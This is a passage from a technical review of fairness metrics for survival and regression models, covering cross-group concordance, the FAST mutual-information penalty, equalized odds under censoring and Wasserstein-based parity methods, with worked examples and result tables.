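| SUPPORT, by gender | 17.5 | 19.1 | 13.1 |
| ROSSI, by race | 11.4 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| COMPAS, by race | 22.4 | 25.2 | 11.8 |
| KKBOX, by gender | 18.9 | 17.8 | 15.0 |

ROSSI covers 432 people released from prison in Maryland, and KKBOX covers subscribers to a music service. The group penalty reduced the imparity every time, but the individual penalty increased it on three of the four datasets, so making predictions more similar for similar people does not guarantee that accuracy will be more similar across groups.

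Censoring limits how much we can learn from any of these numbers. In COMPAS, 73% of people are censored, so in more than half of all pairs both people are censored and it is unknown who reoffended first. Zhang and Weiss (2023), in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, propose checking two extremes, one in which every censored person has the event right after leaving observation and one in which none ever does. The imparity could change a lot between these extremes if the model orders the missing pairs differently from the observed ones.

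### xAUC and xCI

Looking at each direction separately is a more direct way to examine comparisons across groups. Kallus and Zhou did this for yes/no outcomes in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019). Their xAUC for groups a and b is the probability that a random person from a with a positive outcome scores higher than a random person from b with a negative one. Swapping the groups gives a second value, and the disparity is the difference between the two.

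A logistic regression trained on COMPAS data scored defendants on how unlikely they were to commit a violent offense within two years. Within groups, its AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). When a white person did not reoffend and a Black person did, the model ranked the white person higher 81% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the Black person higher only 60% of the time. The scores were well calibrated in both groups, so checking calibration or within-group accuracy would have found little wrong.

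(These results also make the COMPAS figures of Zhang and Weiss look odd. Their ordinary random forest scored 55% for African American defendants and 80% for everyone else. Since both figures include the same cross-group pairs, the within-group figures must be even further apart. The outcomes and models differ, but that is a long way from 0.737 and 0.701.)

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extended the idea to event times. Their group-conditional concordance index is

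xCI_{a,b} = P(r_i > r_j | T_i < T_j, i in group a, j in group b).

Among pairs in which someone from group a has the event before someone from group b, xCI_{a,b} is the fraction that the model ranks in that order. For the four patients, xCI_{A,B} is 1 and xCI_{B,A} is 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the overall concordance index is an average of all the xCI values, including those within groups, each weighted by its share of the comparable pairs. The overall index can therefore be high even when one xCI value is low. Only one of the six pairs among the four patients has B's event before A's, so getting it wrong still leaves an overall concordance of 0.83.

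To correct for censoring, they weight each pair by the inverse of the probability that both patients are still under observation at the earlier event, estimated separately in each group. This allows one group to drop out earlier than the other. They still assume that, within each group, dropping out is unrelated to the event time or the predicted risk.

They applied the index to the FLC data on mortality, to stroke risk in three combined US cohort studies, and to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, which they tested on the health records of about 20,000 patients:

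| Model (groups a and b) | Within a | Within b | a first | b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, Cox (men, women) | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| FLC, Cox without sex | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| FLC, Cox without sex, altered data | 0.596 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.465 |
| Stroke, Cox (Black, white) | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease (men, women) | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

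Removing sex from the FLC model almost eliminated the gap across groups and left the within-group values nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues then raised one blood value and lowered another for every woman in the data. This gave the model without sex a proxy for it, and most of the gap came back. In the PREVENT test, the equations ranked women against other women more accurately than men against other men, but in pairs of one woman and one man, they were more often right when the man had the event first.

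Even a perfectly correct model can have the largest possible gap, though Wang and colleagues read such gaps as a warning that one group will lose out when places are scarce. Suppose everyone in group A has a constant hazard of 2 per year and everyone in group B a constant hazard of 1. A correct model ranks every A patient above every B patient. This ranking matches the outcome only in the two thirds of pairs where the A patient's event comes first, so xCI is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. Making the gap smaller would require either new information about individuals or less accurate predictions. In the formulas of Wang and colleagues, raising one group's predicted risk likewise improves one direction, worsens the other and leaves the order within groups unchanged.

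The stroke result could therefore mean that the model overstates the risk of Black participants, that it correctly reflects a higher rate of stroke among them, or some of both. Comparing predicted with observed rates in each group would help to tell these apart. Kallus and Zhou caution that if the outcome is more common in one group, calling a difference in xAUC unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of being misranked, whichever group they come from.

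### One number from each curve

All of these metrics need a risk r for each patient, and a model that predicts survival curves doesn't supply one. In their earlier paper on concordance, Sonabend and colleagues showed how much depends on the conversion. They fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to a small dataset on rats and computed concordance in several ways:

| How the curves are ranked | Cox | Random forest |
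|---|---|---|
| Survival at the time that most favors the forest | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| Survival at a randomly chosen time | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| Sum of the cumulative hazard | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Mean, with curves dropped to zero at the end | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean, without that correction | 0.141 | 0.104 |
| Antolini's C | 0.852 | 0.757 |

The Cox value hardly changes between summaries, except with the uncorrected mean, because Cox curves never cross and nearly every sensible summary puts them in the same order. The forest's value ranges from 0.757 to 0.897, so a researcher can make either model score higher by choosing the summary after seeing the results. Sonabend and colleagues call this "C-hacking".

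The uncorrected mean is worse than guessing because the curves do not reach zero by the end of the study. If a rat has a 95% chance of surviving the study, only 5% of its distribution falls inside the study, and averaging the times over that part alone gives a very small number. This reverses the ranking, so the safest rats appear to die first.

Antolini's C doesn't require choosing a summary in advance. For each pair of patients, it compares the two survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event, so the same two patients could be ranked in opposite orders depending on whether that event came in year one or year eight. Sonabend and colleagues warn that it isn't comparable with other concordance measures and can't be used to score models that return only a risk.

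The choice matters even more for gaps between groups. Take again the groups with P's curve (early danger) and Q's curve (late decline), and suppose that the curves are exactly right and run straight between the listed times. For events within ten years, the cross-group values are:

| Ranking by | P's group first | Q's group first |
|---|---|---|
| One-year risk | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ten-year risk | 0.00 | 1.00 |
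| Survival at the earlier event (Antolini) | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Depending on the horizon, the same correct predictions favor either P's group or Q's group by the largest possible margin. The ranking of P and Q by summed cumulative hazard also changes with the horizon. Zhang and Weiss use the cumulative hazard at the last event time, which gives the same order as survival at the end of follow-up. Their imparity therefore can't reflect earlier differences between the curves unless the curves also differ at the end.

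*Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) adapts concordance imparity to avoid the conversion by computing concordance for men and women directly from the predicted survival distributions. The result is still a performance gap, because checking the predicted order of events requires recorded event times.

### What Sonabend and colleagues left open

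The experiment with 29 datasets included no prediction-based metrics. For survival models, Sonabend and colleagues had found only the metrics of Keya and colleagues, and described them as applicable only to linear predictors such as those of a Cox model. That rules out most machine learning models, including the random forests in the experiment. In their conclusion, Sonabend and colleagues note that nobody had yet reviewed these metrics for risk predictions and that there was "potential to extend this work to survival distribution predictions".

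As a workaround, they had considered turning survival into a yes/no prediction at a fixed time, such as three years, and applying ordinary fairness metrics. They accept this if the chosen time is exactly when someone makes the decision, but say that it usually isn't. The metrics that Rahman and Purushotham published the same year work with any survival model, but these also compare probabilities at chosen times, not whole distributions.

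The experiment with 29 datasets would be a good first test for a metric that compares whole distributions. Shuffling the features in one half should leave its average predicted curve roughly unchanged, so a metric that compares average curves would probably find almost no difference. But the individual curves would change. High-risk and low-risk patients get different curves in the untouched half, whereas in the shuffled half the curves should bunch around the average, apart from any noise the forest has fitted. A metric that compares the full collection of curves could detect this before any outcomes are known.

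Sonabend and colleagues also suggested deliberately adding bias that starts only after a certain time. If the records are biased from year three onward, the one-year risks in the two groups may look the same, and only a metric that covers the later part of the curves could detect the difference.

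## 2023: making the predicted event time independent of group

Metrics on survival probabilities compare groups at chosen times, and the result can depend on which times are chosen. In the 2023 paper that examined concordance within and across groups, Do and colleagues also proposed a criterion that covers all times at once. Their method, FAST (from "fair survival time"), treats a model's prediction for a person as a random event time and is designed to make that time independent of the person's group.

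### One random time per person

Any survival curve defines a probability distribution from which a random event time can be drawn. Patient P from the earlier examples has a predicted survival of 80% at one year and 76% at two, so a time drawn from P's curve falls in the first year with probability 20% and in the second with probability 4%. T̂ denotes the time drawn from a person's curve. FAST defines demographic parity as statistical independence between T̂ and the group A.

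Now pick a random member of group g and draw a time from that member's curve. The probability that the time is later than t is

P(T̂ > t | A = g) = average of S(t|x) over the members of g.

Independence means that this probability is the same in every group for every t. The criterion therefore requires parity of the average distribution, meaning that the groups' average survival curves are equal at all times. It detects the difference between a group with P's curve and a group with Q's, which are equal at five years but not at one or ten. It also distinguishes a group in which every hazard multiplier is 1 from a group split between 0.2 and 1.8.

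Outside Cox models with a shared baseline, equal averages can still hide differences between individual curves.

Do and colleagues object that the metrics of Keya and colleagues ignore the baseline hazard. They also argue that in a Cox model, even full independence between the score f(x) and the group would not make predicted times fair. This second argument is wrong when the groups share a baseline, because groups with the same distribution of scores then have the same distribution of survival curves. It would hold if each group had its own baseline, but the Cox version of FAST estimates one baseline from everyone's data.

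The baseline matters when parity is only approximate, because it determines how much a difference in multipliers changes survival. A measure based on T̂ reflects this and, unlike the original group metric, doesn't depend on how the model splits the hazard between baseline and multiplier.

### Mutual information

To measure how far T̂ is from independence, FAST uses mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. For a small number of groups it is

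I(A; T̂) = Σ_g p_g ∫ f_g(t) log( f_g(t) / f(t) ) dt,

where p_g is group g's share of the people, f_g is the density of T̂ in group g and f is its density among everyone. It is zero exactly when T̂ is independent of A. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and two equally large groups can reach at most 1 bit, when the time always gives the group away. If everyone in one group has P's curve and everyone in the other has Q's, the result is about 0.18 bits, counting only which of the table's five periods the time falls in (the first year, the second, years three to five, years six to ten, or later).

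Mutual information doesn't depend on whether time is in days or years, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how far apart the groups' predicted times are. Suppose a model predicts that everyone in one of two equal-sized groups will have the event in the first week of year five, and everyone in the other group in the second week. The mutual information is 1 bit, as it would be if the predicted times were decades apart. Do and colleagues list other measures that are also zero only under independence, including the Wasserstein distance, and leave comparing them to future work.

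### The training algorithm

FAST adds the mutual information, multiplied by a weight γ, to the usual training objective. Each step uses a batch of people and has four parts:

1. Draw one time τ for each person from the model's current curve. For a Cox model, this means picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and finding the time at which the predicted probability of the event reaches u. If u is 0.24, patient P gets two years.
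2. Pair the same times with randomly drawn group labels a′, which have no connection to them.
3. Have a second, small neural network ψ score both sets of pairs, and estimate the mutual information as the mean of ψ(a, τ) minus the logarithm of the mean of exp ψ(a′, τ).
4. Adjust the second network to raise this estimate, and adjust the survival model to lower it while still fitting the data.

DeepHit requires an extra step because it draws the event time from separate intervals, and the draw jumps between intervals as the model changes. Using a smoothed version of the draw makes training possible.

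Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. A poor second network can miss patterns and leave the estimate well below the true value, which makes the survival model look fairer than it is.

Do and colleagues count the need for this network as a limitation, since even a linear survival model requires one. The network seems avoidable when there are only a few groups, because one can average the model's predicted curves within each group and put the averages directly into the formula, without random draws. A network is more useful for a continuous attribute such as age.

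### Results on three datasets

Do and colleagues check the results with a companion metric, Gf, the largest difference between any two groups' average survival curves. They compute it at times from the 1st to the 99th percentile and report the average. Zhao and Ng integrate a similar group metric over time, but theirs compares each group with the whole population.

They applied FAST to three kinds of neural network: DeepCox, which is a Cox model, DNNSurv, which learns from pseudo-values, and DeepHit. The groups were men and women in FLChain (the FLC data from the earlier experiments) and in the Framingham heart data, and four racial and ethnic groups in SUPPORT. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk after sorting people into bins by predicted risk. The starting values below are in percentage points, and all results are averages over ten runs:

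| Dataset and model | Gf, no penalty | Change with FAST | Calibration error, no penalty | Change with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLChain, DeepCox | 1.49 | −70.8% | 2.69 | +29.2% |
| FLChain, DNNSurv | 1.20 | −68.6% | 3.55 | +146.9% |
| FLChain, DeepHit | 1.12 | −63.5% | 5.83 | +137.3% |
| Framingham, DeepCox | 0.47 | −3.6% | 4.05 | −2.9% |
| Framingham, DNNSurv | 0.51 | −8.7% | 16.84 | +19.0% |
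| Framingham, DeepHit | 0.67 | −1.4% | 21.32 | +4.8% |
| SUPPORT, DeepCox | 0.60 | −22.8% | 7.10 | +1.4% |
| SUPPORT, DNNSurv | 0.55 | −19.3% | 4.73 | +20.0% |
| SUPPORT, DeepHit | 0.53 | −24.7% | 4.07 | +36.7% |

Gf fell in all nine cases, and concordance never dropped by more than 3%. But the original differences were small, which the percentages don't show. For DeepHit on FLChain, the improvement wasn't worth the loss of calibration, because FAST reduced the difference between men's and women's average curves by 0.7 percentage points but increased the calibration error by 8 points, to almost 14.

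The overall Brier score barely reflected this, rising by only 5.4% for DeepHit and falling slightly for DNNSurv, perhaps partly because of how Do and colleagues define it. In their formula, anyone censored before time t adds nothing to the score at t, and the formula does not reweight the others to compensate. Suppose 15% of people have the event in the first five years and another 15% would have it in the next five, but half of those still event-free at year five are censored then. Among the people who still count at year ten, 39% have had the event, although the true risk is 30%. Such a score favors models that overstate risk. Do and colleagues also used it to choose γ, taking the value that gave the smallest difference in Brier score between groups while the overall score rose by no more than 5%. Since they did not choose γ to minimize Gf, FAST could probably have lowered Gf further.

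Framingham shows why a low Gf can be misleading. During the study, 40% of the men and 25% of the women died. Yet the unpenalized models' average curves for the two sexes differed by only about half a percentage point, so FAST had almost no difference to remove. Sex was not among the features, and the model's average prediction could not match both groups. In the plots for DeepCox, FAST moves the predicted curves toward the middle of the two observed curves. In FLChain, where about 27% of each sex died, it moves them closer to the observed curves.

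A theorem in *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the contrast. It shows that the performance gap between two groups is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the groups' features differ, and the second measures how badly the best single model fits both groups. Making the model's internal representation of people independent of group reduces the first term, but the second stays large if men and women with the same measurements die at different rates.

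The comparison with earlier penalties is less favorable to FAST than it first appears. For DNNSurv, Do and colleagues also tried the group penalty of Rahman and Purushotham, which compares average survival at preset times:

| DNNSurv on | Gf: FAST | Gf: preset times | Calibration error: FAST | Calibration error: preset times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLChain | −68.6% | −50.0% | +146.9% | +4.3% |
| Framingham | −8.7% | −22.8% | +19.0% | +0.5% |
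| SUPPORT | −19.3% | −31.0% | +20.0% | +8.6% |

The simpler penalty lowered Gf more on two of the three datasets and harmed calibration less on all three. Agreement at enough preset times may be a good substitute for agreement at every time, at least when curves are smooth.

For DeepCox, FAST looks much better than its rivals. The group penalty on hazard multipliers raised the Brier score by 14% on FLChain, 37% on Framingham and 39% on SUPPORT, while FAST raised it by at most 1.2%. On FLChain, the group penalty, the individual penalty and the robust training of Hu and Chen gave nearly identical results, with Gf down about 51%, the Brier score up about 14% and calibration error up about 150%, even though Hu and Chen's method minimizes error for the worst-served people and does not compare multipliers. Something the three share, such as their training procedure, is therefore a more likely cause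 than the one Do and colleagues suggest, which is that the rivals ignore the baseline hazard. All three used the whole training set at every step and a likelihood that leaves out the baseline, whereas FAST used small batches and a likelihood that includes it.

### Shortening the men's follow-up

Do and colleagues also tested what happens when one group has less follow-up. In the FLChain training and validation data, they cut the men's maximum follow-up from 15 years to 13, 11, 9 and 7, and marked every man still under observation at the cutoff as censored at that point. In Framingham, they cut it in steps from 35 years to 15. After the cutoff, the data contain only women, so anything a model learns about later years comes from the women.

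Without a penalty, unequal follow-up led to unequal Brier scores for men and women. FAST reduced this gap across the range of cutoffs while keeping the overall Brier score within 5%. The other fairness methods were less effective. The change in follow-up had little effect on concordance but worsened calibration. Do and colleagues conjecture that the change distorts the estimated baseline, which penalties on multipliers cannot correct.

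In FLChain, there is a simpler reason to expect parity to help. Men and women in this dataset die at similar rates, so pulling the men's predicted curves toward the women's roughly supplies the information missing from the shortened records. Where the rates differ, the same penalty would introduce error. The size of the benefit is also hard to judge, because the results are percentage changes relative to models without a penalty. If the gap in those models grows as follow-up gets shorter, a constant 20% reduction still leaves a growing gap.

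The concern behind the test is realistic. Pham and colleagues list unequal censoring rates as one of five sources of bias in survival data, separate from differences in event times. They trained more than 20,000 models on chest X-rays, brain scans and images of the retina, and found that most fairness methods did not consistently reduce performance gaps.

### Equalized odds and the missing event times

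Like Hu and Chen, Pham and colleagues reject demographic parity for attributes that strongly affect risk, such as age. Do and colleagues accept that some diseases affect groups differently, and name equalized odds as a possible extension. Equalized odds is another term for separation. For event times it would require

T̂ ⊥ A | T,

so that among people who really have the event at the same time, the predicted times have the same distribution in every group.

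T is unknown for censored people, who make up 73% of FLChain. Dropping them would bias the sample toward early events. Using the censoring time in place of T would group a man who died in year six with a woman who left the study in year six and may have lived another thirty years.

Xie and Ge (2025), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis*, avoid the full problem by asking yes/no questions at preset times, such as whether a person reoffends within two years. They require

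Ŷ_t ⊥ A | Y_t for each chosen t,

where Ŷ_t is 1 if predicted survival at t is below 50%, and Y_t is 1 if the data contain an event by t. This means equal true positive and false positive rates across groups at each of those times.

Xie and Ge's penalty is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about the group once the outcome is known. *FR-Train* (2020) had already connected this quantity with equalized odds in classification, where all outcomes are available. Xie and Ge estimate it without a second network. They add random noise to each person's risk score, then compare how common the noisy score is among people with the same outcome and group with how common it is among everyone with that outcome.

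Censoring becomes a problem again because Y_t is 0 both for people who leave the study before t without an event and for people known to be event-free at t. Suppose that in each of two groups, 300 out of 1,000 people have the event within two years, and a perfect model identifies exactly those people. The first group has complete follow-up, but in the second, 100 of the 300 drop out before their event. The model's correct predictions for these 100 count as false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 0 in the first group and 100/800, or 12.5%, in the second. The penalty would then push a perfect model toward less accurate predictions.

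Xie and Ge's training procedure can also assign made-up event times to censored people. Each censored person gets an adjustable delay, and if it is above zero, the record is treated as an event at the censoring time plus the delay. The procedure optimizes the delays together with the model to improve both fit and fairness. The made-up times are therefore not estimates of when the events happened, and some may exist only because they reduce the penalty.

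In their tests, the method reduced the gap in true positive rates for all sixteen combinations of dataset and model. The largest improvement they highlight is for a neural Cox model on COMPAS, grouped by ethnicity. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.028 to 0.002 and the gap in false positive rates fell from 0.076 to 0.006, but the AUC also fell, from 0.73 to 0.69. With a linear Cox model on the same data, Hu and Chen's method had a higher AUC than the new method and smaller gaps in both true positive rates (0.005 against 0.009) and false positive rates (0.009 against 0.018).

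Small gaps are hard to interpret because the tables leave out the rates themselves. Only 27% of the people in COMPAS reoffended during the study, so a model may rarely give anyone a predicted survival probability below 50%, and a model that never does has no gap in either rate. The loan test set has only 100 loans, so one or two of them can move a rate by several points. Xie and Ge did not compare their method with FAST.

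The penalty also acts on a single risk score per person. For the Cox and accelerated failure time models in the experiments, that score determines the whole predicted survival curve. DeepHit has no such score, so the method does not yet extend equalized odds to predicted distributions in general.

A more direct calculation is possible when outcomes and groups are categorical. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) estimates the conditional mutual information from observed frequencies and proves that a small value limits what any bounded test can detect. If the value is I, measured with natural logarithms, the average remaining association between prediction and group, given the outcome, is at most √(2I) on a normalized scale. Xu applies the method to classification, but it could also apply to event times grouped into intervals, such as years.

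Censored people would still need handling, and the group-specific censoring weights of Wang and colleagues could be adapted for this. Those weights stop at a cutoff time because they become unstable near the end of follow-up. For equalized odds at time t, one could leave out people whose status at t is unknown and give the others similar weights. In the example with 100 dropouts, this would remove the false positives, because those 100 people would no longer count as event-free. Neither paper tries this combination, which would still assume that within each group, dropping out is unrelated to the event time and the prediction.

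## 2019 to 2026: distances between groups' predictions in fair regression

Some metrics measure how far apart the groups' predictions are, which the mutual information in FAST does not. Several were already used in fair regression, where models predict one number per person, such as a salary or a grade. Demographic parity then requires the predicted numbers to have the same distribution in every group.

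*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) gives a practical reason for comparing the whole distribution of predictions between groups. People who use scores often want to make the final decision themselves, and if the groups have the same distribution of scores, they have the same acceptance rate at any cut-off those people choose.

### Three measures of the difference

Suppose a model predicts salaries in thousands of dollars, and its predictions are spread evenly from 20 to 40 for group A and from 30 to 50 for group B. Let F_A(t) be the share of group A with a prediction of at most t.

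The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

KS = max_t |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

Here it is 0.5. An employer who interviews everyone with a predicted salary above 35, for instance, sees 25% of group A and 75% of group B, and no cut-off gives a larger difference. (Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, which gives 0.25 if the groups are equally large.)

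A small KS distance doesn't rule out a large ratio between acceptance rates. With a KS distance of 0.05, a strict cut-off could accept 6% of one group and 1% of the other. Those rates would fall short of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

For single numbers, the Wasserstein distance has a simple form:

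W = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du,

where Q_A(u) is the prediction at rank u in group A, so that Q_A(0.5) is the group's median. Each member of B is 10 above the member of A with the same rank, so the distance is 10, or $10,000.

These two distances can give very different results. Shifting B's predictions from a range of 60 to 80 to a range of 160 to 180 would raise the Wasserstein distance from 40 to 140 but leave the KS distance at 1. If two groups have identical distributions of predictions, raising 1% of one group's predictions by 1,000 produces a Wasserstein distance of 10, the same as in the salary example, but a KS distance of at most 0.01.

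The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares densities:

KL(A‖B) = ∫ f_A(r) log( f_A(r) / f_B(r) ) dr.

In the salary example, the KL divergence is infinite because A has predictions between 20 and 30 and B has none there. It also depends on the order of the groups. If B's predictions were spread evenly from 20 to 60, KL(A‖B) would be 1 bit and KL(B‖A) would be infinite. Comparing each group with both groups combined avoids the infinite values. The average of these divergences, weighted by group size, is the mutual information that FAST uses, which is 0.5 bits in the salary example.

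### Moving the groups to a common spread

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out which predictions satisfy demographic parity with the smallest mean squared error. Their method starts from an ordinary model f and adjusts each prediction in three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group.
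3. Average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

As a formula, the new prediction for a person with features x in group s is

g(x, s) = Σ_{s′} p_{s′} · Q_{s′}( F_s( f(x, s) ) ).

With equally large groups, A's median member goes from 30 to 35, the average of the two medians, and B's goes from 40 to 35. Both groups end up spread evenly from 25 to 45. This common spread is the Wasserstein barycenter, which has the smallest average squared distance from the original spreads. (The squared distance here averages the squares of the gaps at each rank.)

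Everyone's prediction moves by 5. If the original predictions were right on average for people with the same features and group, the mean squared error rises by 25. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's predictions move further. With 20% of people in A and 80% in B, the medians move from 30 and 40 to 38, so predictions rise by 8 for A and fall by 2 for B. Chzhen and colleagues point out that the total salary bill can change too. For two people, one at each group's median, the combined salary rises from 70 to 76.

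The method keeps the order within each group, but it can give different predictions to people from different groups whose original predictions were equal. For example, a predicted salary of 35 is at the 75th percentile of group A and the 25th percentile of group B, so the method raises it to 40 for a person from A and lowers it to 30 for a person from B. The formula therefore needs each new person's group label. Telling accurate differences from unfounded ones requires more, such as the causal assumptions behind counterfactually fair regression. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a criterion based on outcomes, which limits the average error in each group without requiring similar predictions across groups.

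The adjustment uses only features and group labels, not outcomes, and its fairness guarantee holds however bad the original model is. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected KS distance between two groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group available for the adjustment. This bound is about 0.06 for 10,000 people but 0.3 for 400, so the guarantee is weak for small minorities, though the actual distance may be much lower.

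### Scores without a natural scale

Many scores, like the hazard multipliers in a Cox model, have no natural unit. Stretching the scale where groups agree and squeezing it where they differ lowers the Wasserstein distance relative to the range of scores, even though everyone keeps the same rank. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024) prevents this by replacing each score with its rank in the whole population, scaled from 0 to 1, before computing the distance. The resulting distance equals the average difference between the groups' acceptance rates when the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen person.

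For the salary example, the measure is 0.375, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equally large groups. If it were applied to hazard multipliers, halving all the coefficients would not lower it, whereas doing so lowers the 2020 metrics, which was Hu and Chen's objection to them. But the measure ignores the size of differences. It is at its maximum even if everyone in A has a predicted risk just below 30% and everyone in B has one just above.

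Becker and colleagues apply the same idea to separation by comparing only people with the same yes/no outcome. They contrast this with measures based on the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. Comparing each group's own ROC curve, like comparing concordance within groups, can fail to show that the model favors one group when both face the same cut-off.

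Their results on census data show how misleading a comparison of ROC curves can be. A logistic regression predicted which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. The difference between the ROC curves was 0.050, and 98% of it was in women's favor. Yet whenever the same cut-off was used for both sexes, women who earned more than $50,000 were less likely to score above it than men who did, by an average of 10.7 percentage points. On the COMPAS scores, the ROC difference between Black and white defendants was only 0.016 and not statistically significant, but the difference in true positive rates averaged 16 percentage points, where a "positive" is someone who did not reoffend.

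ROC curves that compare people across groups, as in the work of Kallus and Zhou, did show a large gap in both cases, but they can also miss one. Suppose everyone with the good outcome, in either group, scores higher than everyone with the bad outcome. Then all these ROC curves are perfect, however far apart the groups' scores are among people with the good outcome. Becker and colleagues confirmed this with simulated scores. As they moved the groups apart, neither kind of ROC measure detected the growing difference.

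They also report what share of a difference goes against each group. In data on 1,000 German borrowers, removing sex from the model cut the average difference in true positive rates from 0.083 to 0.048. Before the change, 99% of the difference was against women, and afterwards 93% was in their favor. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), so it is weak evidence that the new model favors women.

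### Parity in part of the range

Full parity changes everyone's prediction, even where no decision depends on it. Three papers from 2026 ask for less.

In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) require parity only at chosen points. For example, a rule might require that half of each group have a predicted salary of at most 35. They note that pay-transparency rules in the EU and the UK already focus on medians and quartiles, and that US lending audits compare approval rates at actual cut-offs. Their method changes the predictions that can cross the threshold with the smallest changes and leaves the others as they are. In the salary example, predictions between 30 and 35 for members of group A rise to just above 35, and predictions between 35 and 40 for members of group B fall to 35.

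*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires groups' predictions to have the same distribution above a threshold. This suits a hospital that monitors only its highest-risk patients, for example. People above a chosen rank in their group get the barycenter prediction, raised to the threshold if necessary. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, capped at the threshold.

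*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) keeps the whole range but allows a Wasserstein distance up to a chosen limit.

Here is what each requirement does to the salary example, with equally large groups:

| Requirement | Mean squared change in predictions | KS distance left | Wasserstein distance left | Above 35 in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 25%, 75% |
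| Full parity | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Wasserstein distance of at most 5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 37.5%, 62.5% |
| Same spread above 35, half of each group there | 13.5 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 50%, 50% |
| Half of each group above 35 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 8.75 | 50%, 50% |

Parity at one threshold requires only a twelfth of the mean squared change in predictions that full parity does, but it doesn't reduce the KS distance at all. If the employer later moves the cut-off to 30, everyone in B but only half of A will be above it. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere. The method also moves a quarter of each group exactly to the threshold, where a small change in the cut-off can reverse many decisions.

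Charpentier and colleagues plot the trade-off for simulated data and for crime rates in 1,994 US communities. Adding thresholds brings the spreads closer together but moves the predictions further from the original ones. Their theoretical guarantee is hard to use at these sample sizes. It bounds the expected violation by a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N, where K is the number of values a prediction can take and N is the number of people available for the adjustment. The experiments use K = 201 by default, and each simulation has 4,000 people in total, so K²/N alone is at least 10.

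Le Nhat and colleagues find a similar pattern for law students' grades, California house prices and the same crime data. As they lower the threshold, so that parity covers more of the range, the KS distance falls and the mean squared error rises.

They also set the number of people above the threshold to whatever minimizes the error, which can change how much of a resource gets handed out. In the salary example, half of all people start out above 35, but the solution with the least error leaves only about 40% of each group there. This lowers the mean squared change slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9, but a program that accepts everyone above 35 loses a fifth of its participants.

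In Wang and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000 people and 50 repetitions, removing almost half of the gap between two groups increased error by about a quarter as much as full parity did. This is roughly what squared error implies, since moving everyone half as far gives a quarter of the squared change. In the table, halving the Wasserstein distance likewise gives a squared change of 6.25, compared with 25 for removing it entirely. The result is therefore a good reason to consider partial parity when squared error is the right measure of harm, but it is not evidence that the last part of a gap is less important.

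The adjustment also depends on which Wasserstein distance is limited. If the limit is on the average gap across ranks, the best solution subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero. With a limit on the root-mean-square gap, it shrinks all gaps by the same factor. With a limit on the largest gap, it reduces only the gaps above the limit. All three limits give the same answer in the salary example, where every gap is 10. In a simulation with an extra difference in the upper tail, limiting the largest gap left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

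### Estimating the distances

The KS and Wasserstein distances between two groups of predictions are easy to compute by sorting, but small samples exaggerate them. With 100 people in each group and no real difference, the KS distance exceeds 0.19 about 5% of the time. Becker and colleagues handle this with permutation tests, in which they shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

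Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, propose another test. They ask how far the data would have to move before the groups' average predictions became equal. For a linear model with coefficients ρ and two groups, their formula simplifies to

p_A · p_B · (difference in average predictions)² / ‖ρ‖².

Halving all the coefficients does not change this ratio, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Changing the units of the features does change it. In simulations, the test produced fewer false positives than permutation tests, and on real data it detected significant gender differences in models of students' grades. In this form, the test cannot detect a difference in spread when the averages are equal.

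The KL divergence is harder to estimate because it needs the ratio of two densities. Li and colleagues mention measures based on probabilistic classification, which Steinberg and colleagues introduced in 2020. The idea is to train a classifier that guesses a person's group from the prediction r. Bayes' rule then gives the density ratio:

f_A(r) / f_B(r) = [P(A|r) / P(B|r)] · [p_B / p_A].

This is most useful for separation with a continuous outcome, because few people share exactly the same outcome, which makes direct comparison difficult. One classifier predicts the group from both the outcome and the model's prediction, and another predicts it from the outcome alone. Comparing the two shows how much the prediction reveals about the group beyond what the outcome does.

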